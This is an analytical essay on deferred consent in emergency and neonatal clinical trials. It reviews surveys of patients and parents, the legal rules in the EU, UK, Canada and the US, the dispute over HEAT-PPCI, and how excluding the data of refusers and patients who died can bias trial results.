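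The critics seem to be right that consent given afterwards cannot settle whether researchers should have enrolled someone. Researchers have to justify enrolment by what they knew at the time: that treatment was urgent, that they could not ask, and that the risk was acceptable. A doctor who could have asked first and didn't cannot make up for it by getting a signature the next day. Asking afterwards is still worthwhile because it gives patients control over the decisions that remain.

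### The tests that stroke researchers apply

In practice, stroke researchers also defend deferred consent on grounds they can check in advance. AcT, a Canadian trial, compared two clot-dissolving drugs, alteplase and tenecteplase. Its investigators published a justification built around three questions, because they wanted something more rigorous than a statement that they had met Canadian policy. The investigators of ACT-GLOBAL, a multinational stroke trial launched in August 2024, published a version with six questions in April 2026:

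1. Does the evidence leave real uncertainty about the research question?
2. Does the trial include standard treatment, so that patients are unlikely to lose by taking part?
3. Is the trial rigorous enough to change practice?
4. Are eligible patients likely to be incapable of consenting?
5. Would asking a relative or other representative delay treatment enough to affect how patients do?
6. Have the researchers taken steps to reduce the harm to patients' autonomy?

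The trial's leaders answered yes to all six for every treatment question currently in the trial. They are judging their own work, so the main benefit is that others can check their reasoning. Publishing that reasoning improves on earlier practice. Faris and colleagues describe a review of 36 stroke trials from 2010 to 2014, nine of which recruited some patients without standard consent. Some of these protocols justified this only by citing an ethics committee's approval.

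Whether asking for consent first causes harmful delay needs evidence from each trial. *MR CLEAN-NO IV*, the protocol of a trial of methods for reopening blocked arteries in the brain, reports that a proper consent process takes more than an hour, even with a representative present. Each hour of delay raises the absolute risk of disability by 6 to 7 percentage points. On those figures, asking first is hard to defend, because it would leave about one extra patient in 15 disabled. But consent need not take an hour. Shamy, Dewar and colleagues found that asking for spoken consent first took only slightly longer at the one AcT centre that tried it. Faris and colleagues report that randomisation was faster under deferred consent in one large stroke trial, but found no difference in another.

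The question about capacity is too lenient because it concerns eligible patients as a group. *MR CLEAN-NO IV* reports that researchers who reviewed a registry of similar patients judged that 80% to 96% had lacked the capacity to decide about a trial, so 40 to 200 in every 1,000 might have been able to answer. Some would have been too frightened or hurried to decide well, but a rough answer from a patient who can still talk seems better than none, because researchers most need to know whether she refuses.

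For AcT, Faris and colleagues also developed a six-step procedure, which includes appointing an ethics lead, putting a patient representative on the steering committee, giving doctors scripts, and surveying participants about deferred consent. They suggest an extra review if more than 3% to 5% of patients withdraw, but admit that no research supports any particular threshold. A low withdrawal rate is also weak evidence that patients accept deferred consent, because a patient who has already had the drug gains little by withdrawing.

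### What the law requires

Emergency research is covered by Article 35 of the European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation, Article 3.8 of Canada's national research policy, and a separate exception in US rules. The UK conditions below come from 2008 legislation on trials with children, and similar provisions for adults date from 2006.

| | When researchers may enrol first | Limits on risk and benefit | What they must do afterwards |
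|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (medicines) | Sudden, serious condition; patient cannot consent; no time to get consent from a representative; no known objection; trial possible only in emergencies | Potential direct benefit; minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment | Seek consent to continue without undue delay; tell anyone who refuses that they may object to the use of their data |
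| United Kingdom | Treatment is urgent; the trial requires urgent action; prior consent is not reasonably practicable; an ethics committee has approved the procedure | Not among these four conditions | Seek consent for the data and for continuing |
| Canada | Serious threat needs immediate intervention; patient lacks capacity; nobody can authorise enrolment in time, despite diligent and documented efforts; no known prior directive | Direct benefit is realistic, or no effective standard care exists; risk is no greater than in standard care, or the likely benefit clearly justifies it | Seek consent to continue |
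| United States | Life-threatening condition; existing treatments unproven or unsatisfactory; consent not feasible; trial impracticable without a waiver | Prospect of direct benefit; reasonable risk | Tell the patient or family as soon as feasible, and say that they may stop at any time |

According to the CONNECT guidance, European directives made no provision for consent in critical care between 2004 and 2008, which prevented trials of emergency treatments for children. Fitzpatrick and colleagues reported in 2022 that about half of EU member states permitted deferred consent. *Brief Consent Methods Enable Rapid Enrollment in Acute Stroke Trial* notes that many researchers do not use deferred consent even where the law allows it.

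Because deferred consent requires a realistic direct benefit, Faris and colleagues conclude that researchers should reserve it for phase III trials, the large trials that test whether a promising treatment works. In practice, researchers also use it in earlier phases. *Dual thrombolytic therapy with mutant pro-urokinase and small bolus alteplase* is the protocol of DUMAS, a Dutch phase II trial that used deferred consent to test a modified clot-dissolving drug. The less researchers know about a drug, the harder it is to claim that its risks are minimal compared with standard treatment.

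The United States does not recognise deferred consent. Its exception to informed consent requires researchers to consult the communities from which patients will come, announce the trial publicly before and after it runs, and set up an independent committee to monitor the data. They must also try to reach a relative in time for the relative to object, and some trials let people refuse in advance. Woolfall, Frith and colleagues (2015) write in *15 minute consultation* that the consultation rules have led to inconsistent practice and costly delays. The US system amounts to a waiver followed by an opt-out, because an American patient stays in the trial unless she objects, whereas a Canadian patient who recovers has to agree before the trial may continue with her.

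### Data from people who refuse or die before anyone asks

If researchers may use data only from people who agree, patients who die before they can be asked are left out of the results unless someone else can agree for them. This can seriously distort a trial whose main outcome is death.

Suppose that in a trial, 300 of 1,000 patients die under the standard treatment (30%) and 250 of 1,000 die under the new one (25%). In each group, the researchers lose the data of half the patients who die, because nobody could ask them for consent in time and their relatives never replied. They also lose the data of the 2% of survivors who refuse consent. This leaves 150 deaths and 686 survivors in the standard group, an observed mortality of 17.9%, and 125 deaths and 735 survivors in the new group, an observed mortality of 14.5%. The observed difference is 3.4 percentage points, although the true difference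 is 5.

With complete data, the trial suggests that doctors would save one life for every 20 patients they gave the new treatment. With some data missing, it suggests one for every 29. If the treatments were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the complete data about 1% of the time, and at least as large as the one in the incomplete data about 6% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the trial with missing data therefore fails to show that a life-saving treatment works.

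The odds of dying (deaths divided by survivors) are still 22% lower with the new treatment in the incomplete data, as they are in the complete data, because the researchers lost the same proportion of deaths and the same proportion of survivors from each group. This is no longer true if the losses differ between groups. For example, the new treatment might delay some deaths by a few days, giving researchers more time to find relatives and ask for their consent. If the researchers then lose only 30% of the deaths in that group, the better treatment appears to be the worse one.

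| Data lost | Observed mortality, standard treatment | Observed mortality, new treatment | Apparent benefit of the new treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 of 1,000 (30.0%) | 250 of 1,000 (25.0%) | 5.0 points |
| Half of deaths and 2% of survivors | 150 of 836 (17.9%) | 125 of 860 (14.5%) | 3.4 points |
| As above, but only 30% of deaths under the new treatment | 150 of 836 (17.9%) | 175 of 910 (19.2%) | −1.3 points |
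| No deaths and 10% of survivors | 300 of 930 (32.3%) | 250 of 925 (27.0%) | 5.2 points |

These numbers are invented, but the problem occurs in real trials. Guinchard and colleagues cite a Dutch intensive care study in which a treatment effect disappeared once the researchers excluded patients without deferred consent. CERTA's own losses instead made mortality look higher than it was, because all 27 patients it lost through refusals and missing forms were long-term survivors. Excluding the 134 patients who stayed in under waivers would have been a much bigger loss. At the main hospital, where details were available, most waivers were for patients who had died early or whose doctors had withdrawn life support.

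Many trials now keep the data of patients who die. *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* explains that Dutch law waives consent if a patient dies before anyone can ask. The DUMAS researchers tell the patient's representative about the trial but include the data in every analysis. In PASTA, the lead researcher at the hospital signs a declaration taking responsibility for using the patient's routine records, partly to avoid distressing the family. The CONNECT guidance is more cautious about children. It recommends asking bereaved parents for consent, since they might otherwise never learn that their child was in a trial. If the parents don't reply to a letter, an ethics committee may allow researchers to use anonymised data, and the letter should explain this.

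Keeping these data seems right. Losing them does the most damage to the results, and the researchers are not overriding anyone's refusal.

Deciding what to do with the data of patients who refuse is harder. Swiss law required the CERTA team to destroy these data, so the team could not check whether those patients differed from the rest. The DUMAS protocol argues that deletion can harm the patients who did consent. People who suffer a serious complication may be more likely to refuse, and if their records are deleted, a dangerous drug will look safer than it is. The FDA takes this view in its guidance on withdrawals, which requires researchers to keep data collected before a participant leaves. But the use of her data may be the only thing a patient can still refuse, and if researchers keep all of it anyway, her refusal has no effect.

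As a compromise, the DUMAS researchers delete a refuser's record but keep an anonymised entry showing whether the patient had a brain haemorrhage with symptoms or died in hospital. This protects other patients and does little harm to the person who refused. It would have prevented most of the distortion in the example if all the deaths had occurred in hospital. But researchers should tell patients about the entry when they ask for consent. Otherwise someone who refuses will wrongly believe she has removed all her data from the trial.

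## Deferred consent in emergency trials with adults and children

Most people who learn that researchers have already enrolled them in an emergency trial agree to stay in it, and most say they do not mind having been asked late. Mahon, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Views on consent approaches used in emergency and critical care research*, reviewed 145 studies, 30 of which dealt with deferred consent. Between 61% and 100% of former trial participants and the relatives who had decided for them found deferred consent acceptable, except in one stroke trial where many disagreed with it. The strength of this evidence depends on whom the researchers were able to ask and what they asked.

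### Adults with strokes and brain haemorrhages

AcT, the Canadian trial of two clot-dissolving drugs, deferred consent wherever the local ethics board allowed it, according to *Brain Frailty and Functional Outcomes After Thrombolysis for Acute Ischemic Stroke*. *Consent-Related Outcomes in the Alteplase Compared to Tenecteplase Trial* (Shamy, Dewar and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,537 of the 1,600 patients were enrolled with deferred consent, and that 1,454 of them (95%) later consented to continue. Some of the other 83 may have died or lost touch with the hospital rather than refused. If all 83 refused, the refusal rate was slightly above the 3% to 5% at which Faris and colleagues suggest an extra review.

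Shamy and colleagues also surveyed participants at three of the 22 hospitals. Of those who replied, 86% agreed with deferring consent in AcT, and 76% agreed with it in any acute stroke trial. Some people evidently accept deferred consent when a trial compares two similar drugs, but not as a general rule.

In CONTRAST, a group of four Dutch stroke trials, researchers asked for consent as soon as possible after treatment. *Patient and proxies' attitudes towards deferred consent in randomised trials* (van den Bos, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 16 patients and seven relatives up to 11 months after they had consented. Twenty of the 23 found deferred consent acceptable, including three who thought researchers need not ask at all. One relative objected, saying "What's done is done. Then you can't really go back", and two other relatives had no clear opinion.

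Only five of the 23 knew that their treatment had been assigned at random. Most thought taking part meant only that researchers would monitor their recovery. A patient who believes this has not really approved of what happened to her, because she does not know the trial affected her treatment. The interviews also left out everyone who had refused consent and patients with severe aphasia, a loss of language that can follow a stroke.

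ULTRA, another Dutch trial, tested tranexamic acid, a drug that stops blood clots from breaking down, in people with bleeding around the brain. Patients received it for at most 24 hours, so many had already had the full dose when researchers asked for consent. For *Deferred Consent in an Acute Stroke Trial*, Koopman, Verbaan and colleagues (2021) posted questionnaires to 135 patients between seven months and four and a half years after enrolment. Of the 89 patients or relatives who replied, 82 (92%) agreed with deferring consent, one disagreed and six did not answer. None said the procedure had reduced their trust in doctors or in research.

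But when asked which procedure they would prefer, only 31 of the 89 (35%) chose deferred consent. Another 32 had no preference, 15 wanted researchers to ask beforehand, and eight preferred to consent to research without an explanation of its content. The 92% therefore shows that people tolerated deferred consent, but not that they wanted it.

Doctors disagreed more sharply. All 13 surveyed doctors from hospitals that had joined ULTRA found deferred consent ethically acceptable, compared with only one of seven from hospitals that had declined to join. Three of those seven said the consent procedure was a reason for declining. A survey of only the participating hospitals would have missed nearly all of this opposition.

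Being operated on without being asked is more serious than being given medication for a day without being asked. In 2026, Wolsink, Schreuder and Boogaarts published a telephone survey from the Dutch ICH Surgery Trial, which studies surgery for bleeding inside the brain. Of 100 respondents, 88 agreed with deferred consent, three disagreed, and nine were indifferent or could not answer. The researchers phoned whoever had given the initial consent, so the survey left out people who had refused. The abstract does not give the interval between enrolment and the call.

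Acceptance was therefore about as high as in the drug trials. However, while 78% of respondents felt sufficiently informed about the trial, only 48% felt sufficiently informed about deferred consent. Many of those who approved of the procedure must therefore have felt insufficiently informed about it.

Patients in ESCAPE, an earlier stroke trial, were much less favourable. It compared standard care with and without a procedure to reopen the blocked artery, and the procedure proved very beneficial. According to van den Bos and colleagues, patients generally disapproved of deferred consent, and may have felt that the control group had missed out on an effective treatment. Yet none of those surveyed withdrew. Similarly, the one relative who objected to deferred consent in the ULTRA survey had agreed that the patient should stay in the trial. People may therefore stay in a trial despite objecting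 to how researchers enrolled them.

### Parents of seriously ill children

CATCH, a British trial, compared three kinds of catheter (a tube that doctors place in a large vein) to see whether coatings prevented infections. Hospitals already used all three. When a child was having planned surgery, staff asked the parents for consent beforehand. In emergencies, doctors inserted the catheter first, and staff usually approached the parents for consent within 48 hours.

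For *How parents and practitioners experience research without prior consent (deferred consent)*, Woolfall, Frith and colleagues (2015) collected questionnaires from 275 parents, out of 774 eligible families. Some parents joined the study while their child was in hospital, and others received the questionnaire by post, perhaps more than two years after their child had entered the trial. In the emergency group, 145 of 156 parents (93%) were satisfied with the consent process and none was dissatisfied.

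Woolfall and colleagues then interviewed 20 families, 14 of whom had been approached for deferred consent. Some parents said they were briefly shocked or angry to learn that their child had been, or could have been, in a trial without their agreement. These feelings passed once staff explained why they had not asked first and that the catheters were already in ordinary use. Some parents were also distressed because staff had raised the trial at a bad moment. Staff were nervous about the first few conversations but became more comfortable with practice.

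CATCH used both procedures, so it allows a rough comparison. Among parents who returned questionnaires, 16 of the 118 asked before planned surgery (14%) had refused, compared with 8 of the 157 asked after an emergency (5%). The two groups were in very different situations, so timing may not explain the whole gap. Still, some parents who would have refused beforehand may have seen no point in refusing once the catheter was in place.

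Only eight of the 275 parents had lost their child, and only two bereaved parents gave interviews. Bereaved families made up a larger share of the respondents in an earlier survey, *What Parents of Children Who Have Received Emergency Care Think about Deferring* (2012). Gamble, Nadel and colleagues wrote to 220 families who belonged to a British meningitis charity and whose child had fallen ill in the previous five years, and asked them about a hypothetical trial of two emergency fluids that doctors already used widely. Sixty-eight families replied, 19 of them bereaved.

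About two-thirds of parents would have let doctors enrol their child without explaining the trial first. Bereaved parents were about as willing as the others (13 of 18 against 32 of 48). The two groups differed more on what doctors should do if a child died before they had mentioned the trial. Twelve of 18 bereaved parents disagreed that it would be better never to tell the family, compared with 18 of 49 parents whose children had recovered. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that parents of survivors are a poor guide to what bereaved parents want to know. It also supports the CONNECT guidance's advice to approach bereaved parents.

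Not all bereaved parents wanted to be told. One wrote that since doctors used both fluids anyway, "I would be happy to be ignorant of this". Parents who answered a question about when to raise the subject disagreed. Those whose children had recovered suggested times ranging from immediately after a child's death to about two weeks later, while one bereaved parent had needed almost six weeks before she could face discussing what had happened.

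Furyk (2017) reports interviews with 39 parents whose children had visited one of three Australian emergency departments in about the previous three months. The children had had either a mild infection of the small airways or an uncomplicated seizure caused by fever, and none had been in a trial. Most parents supported deferred consent, but one of the few who opposed it said "control had been taken away".

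Many of the Australian parents confused research with treatment. One would accept deferred consent "if it was going to save his life", though no one can promise that in a trial. These parents also had to imagine a far more serious emergency than their own, so their answers are weaker evidence than the CATCH parents' answers.

### Who is missing from the surveys

Some patients die before anyone can ask their opinion, and their families are hard to reach. *Deferred consent in emergency neurocritical research* reports on two groups of patients with severe brain injuries, about a third of whom died in hospital. Researchers were more likely to obtain consent for patients who survived. A survey that contacts only people who consented will therefore over-represent those for whom things went well.

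Researchers who surveyed patients and families from INCEPTION, a Dutch trial for people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, tried harder than most to include the bereaved. The trial compared ordinary resuscitation with resuscitation using a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. At the seven hospitals in the survey, 57 of the 88 patients had died before researchers could obtain consent. According to *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent*, the researchers could approach only eight of those 57 families, mostly because contact details were missing.

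Thirty-two survivors and relatives answered, a median of 4.6 years after the cardiac arrest. Twenty-six (81%) thought it had been appropriate to enrol the patient without prior consent, and three disagreed. But the researchers had hoped to reach 105 people, and they don't know what the 73 who did not answer thought. The 26 who approved are about a quarter of the full group.

| Trial or survey | Who answered | How long afterwards | Who was missing | Support for deferred consent |
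|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcT (Shamy and colleagues) | Participants at three hospitals | Not given | Participants at 19 other hospitals | 86% agreed |
| CONTRAST (van den Bos and colleagues) | 16 patients, 7 relatives | Up to 11 months after consent | People who refused; patients with severe aphasia | 20 of 23 accepted it |
| ULTRA (Koopman and colleagues) | 89 patients or relatives | 7 months to 4.5 years | Families of patients who had died; some patients with cognitive deficits | 82 of 89 agreed |
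| Dutch ICH Surgery Trial (Wolsink and colleagues) | 100 patients or relatives | Not given | People who refused | 88 of 100 agreed |
| INCEPTION (*Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent*) | 9 survivors, 23 relatives | Median 4.6 years | 49 of 57 families of patients who died before consent | 26 of 32 agreed |
| CATCH, emergency group (Woolfall and colleagues) | 157 parents | From the hospital stay to perhaps over two years | Nearly two-thirds of eligible families, counting both groups | 145 of 156 satisfied |
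| Meningitis charity (Gamble and colleagues) | 68 families | Up to five years after the illness | 152 families who did not reply | 45 of 66 willing |
| Australian interviews (Furyk) | 39 parents | Up to about three months after the visit | Parents of critically ill children | General but not universal |

People who did not answer these surveys did not necessarily oppose deferred consent. In the INCEPTION survey, bereaved relatives seemed no more critical than survivors, though the numbers were small. In the meningitis survey, bereaved parents were no less willing than the others. A few people who had refused to join ULTRA answered its survey, and their reasons for refusing did not include deferred consent. But bereaved people who join a charity or agree to further research may differ from those who want nothing more to do with the hospital.

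Even people who do answer may be judging how things turned out rather than how researchers enrolled them. One parent in the meningitis survey, whose son had recovered, wrote "I would have sued anyone that moved if he had died". Mahon and colleagues found that acceptance varied with whether patients had done well or badly. In one study, people viewed their inclusion more favourably when they learned that the trial had good results, and less favourably when the results were bad.

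The wording of the question also matters. Surveys often explain why researchers could not ask first and then invite people to agree. This can show whether the explanation satisfies people, but it makes disagreement seem unreasonable. The ULTRA survey's second question, about which procedure people preferred, was more informative.

Despite these weaknesses, Mahon and colleagues found several consistent results across the studies. People wanted researchers to involve patients and relatives whenever possible. They did not prefer deferred consent if a relative could decide beforehand. Most parents thought staff should wait until a child's condition was stable before discussing the trial. For adults, there was no consensus on how long to wait, though early information helped people make sense of the later conversation. People often remembered or understood little of what researchers told them.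 The review excluded newborn trials, which raise some different problems.

### The dispute over HEAT-PPCI

In HEAT-PPCI, a British trial of heparin and bivalirudin for heart attacks, researchers first raised the trial with patients the day after randomisation, and only four of 1,829 refused consent.

Sahan, Cowan and Sheehan (2025), in *The role of the enrolling clinician in emergency research*, quote the investigators' aim of enrolling "Every Patient, Every Time". The investigators pointed out that trials often fail to approach very sick, elderly or poor people, women and members of ethnic minorities. They hoped that randomising nearly everyone would produce results that applied to ordinary patients. Hoole (2014) notes that three British ethics committees had approved the design, including the use of data from patients who died before researchers could ask for their consent. These patients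 made up about 1% of the total, according to the NHS's *Unfractionated heparin versus bivalirudin in primary percutaneous coronary intervention*.

When the investigators presented the trial at an American cardiology conference in 2014, the consent procedure caused almost as much argument as the finding that heparin was safer. The Hospitalist's *Delayed consent in HEAT-PPCI draws criticism* quotes William O'Neill, a panellist, as "extremely bothered" that the investigators had enrolled patients without permission. Cardiovascular News' *Use of delayed consent in HEAT-PPCI was “entirely ethical”* reported that Gregg Stone, another cardiologist, said the trial might violate the Declaration of Helsinki, the international code for medical research. Stone had been an investigator in an earlier trial that favoured bivalirudin.

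David Shaw defended the trial in the Lancet, arguing that the two licensed drugs were in equipoise and that a doctor in ordinary care would choose one without involving the patient. NEJM (2014) also quotes his remark that much of the opposition came from doctors "with close industry ties". Such ties may explain some of the anger, but they do not show that the objection is wrong.

Shaw's main argument is stronger, but it does not justify saying nothing to a patient who is awake and able to answer. In almost all earlier trials for this kind of heart attack, researchers had asked for consent first, as Relias Media's *Informed consent and STEMI research participants controversy* points out, and a short form could have covered the essentials.

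Sahan and colleagues think the investigators misused their permission by applying it to the whole trial. In their view, a doctor with approval to enrol patients without consent may do so only after considering whether the particular patient or a relative could be asked. They also imagine a doctor called Ken, who leaves two eligible patients out of a head injury trial. One is 75 and looks frail. The other is 19 and has signs of a developmental disorder, and Ken is reluctant to enrol him without talking to someone who knows him.

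The first part of this proposal seems right, but Ken's hunches are harder to defend. If doctors leave out patients who look frail, the trial will produce little evidence about them, which is the problem HEAT-PPCI was designed to fix. And if experts do not know which treatment is better, Ken does not clearly protect these patients by giving them the standard one.

### Asking briefly beforehand

VALIDATE-SWEDEHEART, a Swedish trial, compared the same two drugs as HEAT-PPCI but asked patients for consent first. Those with the most urgent kind of heart attack gave spoken consent in front of a witness before the procedure on their arteries and confirmed it in writing afterwards. Less urgent patients gave written consent beforehand. *Patient experience of the informed consent process during acute myocardial infarction* (Olsson, Ring and colleagues, 2020) reports that 93.9% of the patients agreed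 and 6.1% declined.

In HEAT-PPCI, 0.2% of patients refused. At the Swedish rate, about 110 would have refused instead of four. That figure is only a rough guide because the countries and patients differed, but the difference is in the same direction as the one between the two groups of parents in CATCH.

However, some people refuse before treatment because they have too little time to decide. Olsson and colleagues cite an earlier heart attack trial in which 61% of those who declined said they had had too little time to consider it. Mahon and colleagues describe a study in which 29% of relatives who had refused on behalf of critically ill patients would have agreed if researchers had approached them later. The share of people who object to a trial is therefore probably lower than the refusal rate before treatment and higher than the refusal rate afterwards.

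A week after enrolment, research nurses phoned 414 of the Swedish patients who had agreed to take part. Nearly all (94%) remembered being asked, and 85% of those described it as a positive experience. When the nurses asked whether it would have been better to find out only later, 68% said they wanted to be consulted first, 5% preferred to be asked afterwards, and 27% thought it did not matter. The survey excluded patients who had declined. The nurses also worked on the trial, which may have made criticism awkward.

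These answers seem to conflict with the high approval for deferred consent in AcT and ULTRA. One explanation is that heart attack patients are usually awake and able to talk, while stroke patients often are not. Another is that people tend to approve of whichever procedure they went through, as patients did in the Dutch study of leftover tissue. Both explanations are probably true, so researchers should be careful about treating satisfaction with one procedure as evidence against another.

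Asking patients for consent first does not ensure that they understand the trial. Dickert, Scicluna and colleagues (2019), in *Emergency Consent*, interviewed 176 people who had given prior consent in American stroke and heart attack trials, on average about two to three years earlier. Most were glad that researchers had asked, though 16% of the stroke group and 26% of the heart attack group would have preferred not to be asked. Among those asked what the study was about, only 18% of the stroke group and 6% of the heart attack group said that it compared treatments. Memory fades over that time, but the results suggest that asking late was not the only cause of the confusion in CONTRAST.

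Brief consent can also speed up enrolment. TICH-2, an international trial of tranexamic acid for bleeding inside the brain, let patients or relatives sign a one-page sheet of about 290 words before enrolment and complete the full form later. The standard information sheet for patients was four pages and nearly 2,500 words. *Brief Consent Methods Enable Rapid Enrollment in Acute Stroke Trial* reports that the median time from brain scan to randomisation was 55 minutes when patients used the short sheet and 75 minutes when they used the full one. When relatives signed, the medians were 69 and 90 minutes. The researchers did not assign the forms at random, but enrolment within three hours was still more likely with the short sheet after they adjusted for other differences.

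Of the 771 people enrolled with brief consent, only two withdrew when staff asked for full consent. But staff had not obtained full consent for 105 by the time they left hospital or died, in 38 cases because the patient had died and in another 38 because the patient lacked capacity and no relative was available. Brief consent therefore leaves some of the same gaps as deferred consent. In 188 cases, an independent doctor gave the first signature because the patient could not decide and no relative was there, which adds a check on the researchers but gives the patient no say.

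The median time from arrival to randomisation was 32 minutes at the AcT hospital that asked for spoken consent first and 29 minutes under deferred consent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the artery-opening trials, each hour of delay added 6 to 7 percentage points to the risk of disability. If delay does as much harm here, and asking does take three minutes, then asking first would leave roughly one more patient in 300 disabled. That harm matters, but it seems small enough to justify a short question to patients who can answer it. Deferred consent would then be for patients who cannot answer and have no relative present.

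FEAST, a trial of emergency fluids for critically ill children in Africa, combined the two approaches. Staff gave parents a brief explanation and asked for spoken agreement before treatment, then for full consent afterwards. Woolfall and colleagues describe a study of the trial in which staff and parents saw the first step as protecting the interests of both researchers and parents. The researchers who conducted the study, however, doubted that parents could understand the request or decide freely at the height of their child's illness.

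Mahon and colleagues describe a children's trial, apparently FEAST, that used the same two steps. Staff questioned whether the first agreement was valid because many parents could not remember giving it. Most of the staff still thought that researchers should not have to ask for a signature if a child died after the parents had agreed aloud. The spoken agreement may have been too hurried to count as informed consent, but it let parents keep their child out of the trial before treatment began, if they felt able to say no.

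## Deferred consent in trials with newborn babies

A newborn baby has never had any wishes about research, so researchers can't try to work out what the baby would have said, as they can with an unconscious adult. The baby also won't be able to answer for many years. Only a parent can give permission, so a parent who agrees the next day is approving something that happened to someone else.

A mother who has just given birth is usually in the hospital, awake, and legally competent to decide for her child. Deferred consent in stroke trials, by contrast, relies on patients being unable to answer and relatives being out of reach. According to *Updated recommendations for the design of therapeutic trials for neonatal seizures*, emergency rules in the US, the EU and Japan let researchers enrol patients before getting consent only if no legal representative can consent while the treatment could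 still work. The case for deferring consent in newborn trials therefore depends on there being too little time to ask, or on a parent in labour or shock being unable to decide.

### SafeBoosC-III

SafeBoosC-III tested whether monitoring oxygen levels in the brain helps extremely premature babies. In the monitored group, staff placed a near-infrared sensor on each baby's head within six hours of birth and used its readings to guide treatment for the first three days. The other group received usual care. The trial enrolled 1,601 babies at 70 centres in 17 countries. Because national laws differ, the protocol let each centre apply to use prior consent, deferred consent, opt-out or a combination.

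*Alternative consent methods used in the multinational, pragmatic, randomised clinical trial SafeBoosC-III* (Vestager, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of the lead investigators, with data from 61 centres. Forty-three centres used only prior consent, seven used only deferred consent, and 11 used more than one method. Six centres used opt-out alongside another method, and only 16 babies entered the trial that way. Ethics committees turned down six applications to use opt-out.

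Staff enrolled 504 babies with deferred consent, nearly a third of the total, and the parents of 18 (3.6%) then refused. Parents withdrew three (0.3%) of the 1,082 babies enrolled with prior consent.

These two rates measure different things, because parents who were asked first and refused are not among the 1,082. Under deferral, the babies of parents who objected were already enrolled. Deferral put 18 babies into a trial their parents did not want, but the figures don't show that it makes parents more likely to object. To compare how willing the two groups of parents were, we would need to know how many refused beforehand, which Vestager and colleagues do not report.

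If parents refused, the protocol required staff to stop the monitoring and leave out the baby's data. Parents who refused on the first day could still prevent most of the three days of monitoring.

One family's change of mind is hard to interpret. A duty doctor gave them the consent form in the intensive care unit over a long weekend, and they refused, saying staff had already asked them too many times during the pregnancy to join studies. Five days later another doctor took them out of the unit and explained the trial in detail, and they agreed. They said the information had changed their minds, which may well be true. But they had also been asked a second time after complaining of too many requests, and by then the three days of monitoring would have been over. Their baby was in the group without the monitor, so they could only decide whether the trial could use the data.

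### What the ethics committees decided

Six committees raised queries about consent. The five in Europe reached very different conclusions about the same trial.

| Country | What the centre applied for | What the committee decided |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Deferred consent | Refused it, and noted that opt-out is illegal |
| Greece | Prior consent, opt-out, and deferral in rare cases | Allowed the first two but not deferral |
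| Spain (one centre) | All three | Approved them after the investigator explained that babies in the control group would lose nothing and the others might benefit |
| Spain (another centre) | All three | Approved them, but suggested insisting that parents must consent |
| Switzerland | Prior and deferred consent | Approved a revised plan under which staff ask first whenever possible |

At the first Spanish centre, the committee's president thought the trial should not need parental consent at all, because the monitoring could count as routine practice.

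The Danish committee found that neither the six-hour limit nor the mother's situation justified deferral, since she is always in the hospital. Vestager and colleagues add that parents cannot generally be called incompetent, even right after an extremely premature birth. This reasoning is persuasive for most births, because six hours is much longer than stroke researchers have, and centres obtained consent in advance for two-thirds of the babies in the trial. In another trial of brain oxygen monitoring, *Cerebral Oximetry–Guided Treatment and Cerebral Oxygenation in Extremely Preterm Infants*, three Australian sites deferred consent for up to five days, while two sites in other countries obtained it before birth or within six hours after birth.

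But the mother is not always in the same hospital as the baby. The Greek investigators had asked to defer consent only in very specific cases, such as when a baby arrived from another hospital and a single mother had serious complications after the birth. This is close to the situation of an unconscious stroke patient with no relative present. The committee still refused, reasoning that the trial might change the course of the baby's illness and that parents should agree to that in advance, even if the change was for the better. Vestager and colleagues count only Denmark's decision as a refusal of deferral, but the Greek committee also refused it, and its decision is harder to defend than Denmark's.

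*Multimodal Monitoring of Hemodynamics in Neonates With Extremely Low Gestational Age* describes a trial in Edmonton that combined the same kind of brain monitoring with ultrasound scans of the heart. A Canadian committee accepted deferred consent because many North American units increasingly treat the brain monitoring as standard care and doctors everywhere accept the scans. These reasons suggest that the risk was low, but they don't explain why staff could not ask the parents first.

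Danish committees do sometimes approve deferred consent. NONA-LISA compares fentanyl, a painkiller, with salt water before doctors pass a thin tube into a premature baby's windpipe to deliver surfactant, a substance that helps the lungs stay open. It was the third neonatal trial in Denmark to obtain approval for deferred consent, according to *Can non-pharmacological comfort care replace fentanyl in LISA?* (Breindahl, Henriksen and colleagues, 2025). In its feasibility study, the median time from a baby meeting the criteria to the start of the procedure was 30 minutes, which left far less time to ask parents than in SafeBoosC-III. Staff randomised 18 babies, and the parents of 17 agreed afterwards. The other family was not proficient in Danish or English. Deferral let staff enrol that baby before finding out whether they could explain the trial to the parents.

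### Whether distress is a reason not to ask

Some parents are in no state to decide about a trial. Vestager and colleagues describe sudden, catastrophic births after which the mother is ill or recovering from an anaesthetic and the father fears for both her and the baby. They also describe parents who stay calm, take in what doctors tell them and make considered choices. A rule that treats all parents of premature babies as too upset to decide would be wrong about many of them.

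Doctors also ask women in labour to consent to epidurals and caesareans. If pain and fear made consent to a trial worthless, they would make consent to these procedures worthless too. A trial is harder to understand than an epidural, because parents must understand that chance will decide their baby's care, but a poor decision about a trial does less harm. A mother who refuses a caesarean she needs may lose her baby, while she gives up little by refusing a trial if experts really do not know which treatment is better.

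Distress impairs a parent's ability to authorise enrolment more than their control over it. A frightened mother may not understand enough to authorise her baby's enrolment, but she can usually say that she doesn't want it. So distress seems to be a reason to give parents a short explanation and an easy way to refuse, rather than to tell them nothing.

If staff make the decision and avoid parents who look upset, they will tend to leave out the sickest babies. Vestager and colleagues note that babies who enter trials soon after birth with parental consent are typically healthier and have better-educated parents than those who do not.

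Even when consent is deferred, staff may have to approach parents at a terrible time. The baby may still be in danger the next day, and some mothers in neoGASTRIC were exhausted when staff approached them within hours of the birth. If researchers wait longer, parents may be calmer but have less left to decide. One SafeBoosC-III centre debated how long after the birth it was ethical to ask, and settled on "as soon as possible".

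### Consent before birth

Researchers could avoid both problems by asking for consent during pregnancy. This works best when doctors expect a premature birth and the mother spends days or weeks in hospital beforehand. Vestager and colleagues point out that even then the question is hypothetical, because the birth may be postponed until the baby is too mature for the trial. A doctor at one centre thought that asking just gave the parents something else to worry about.

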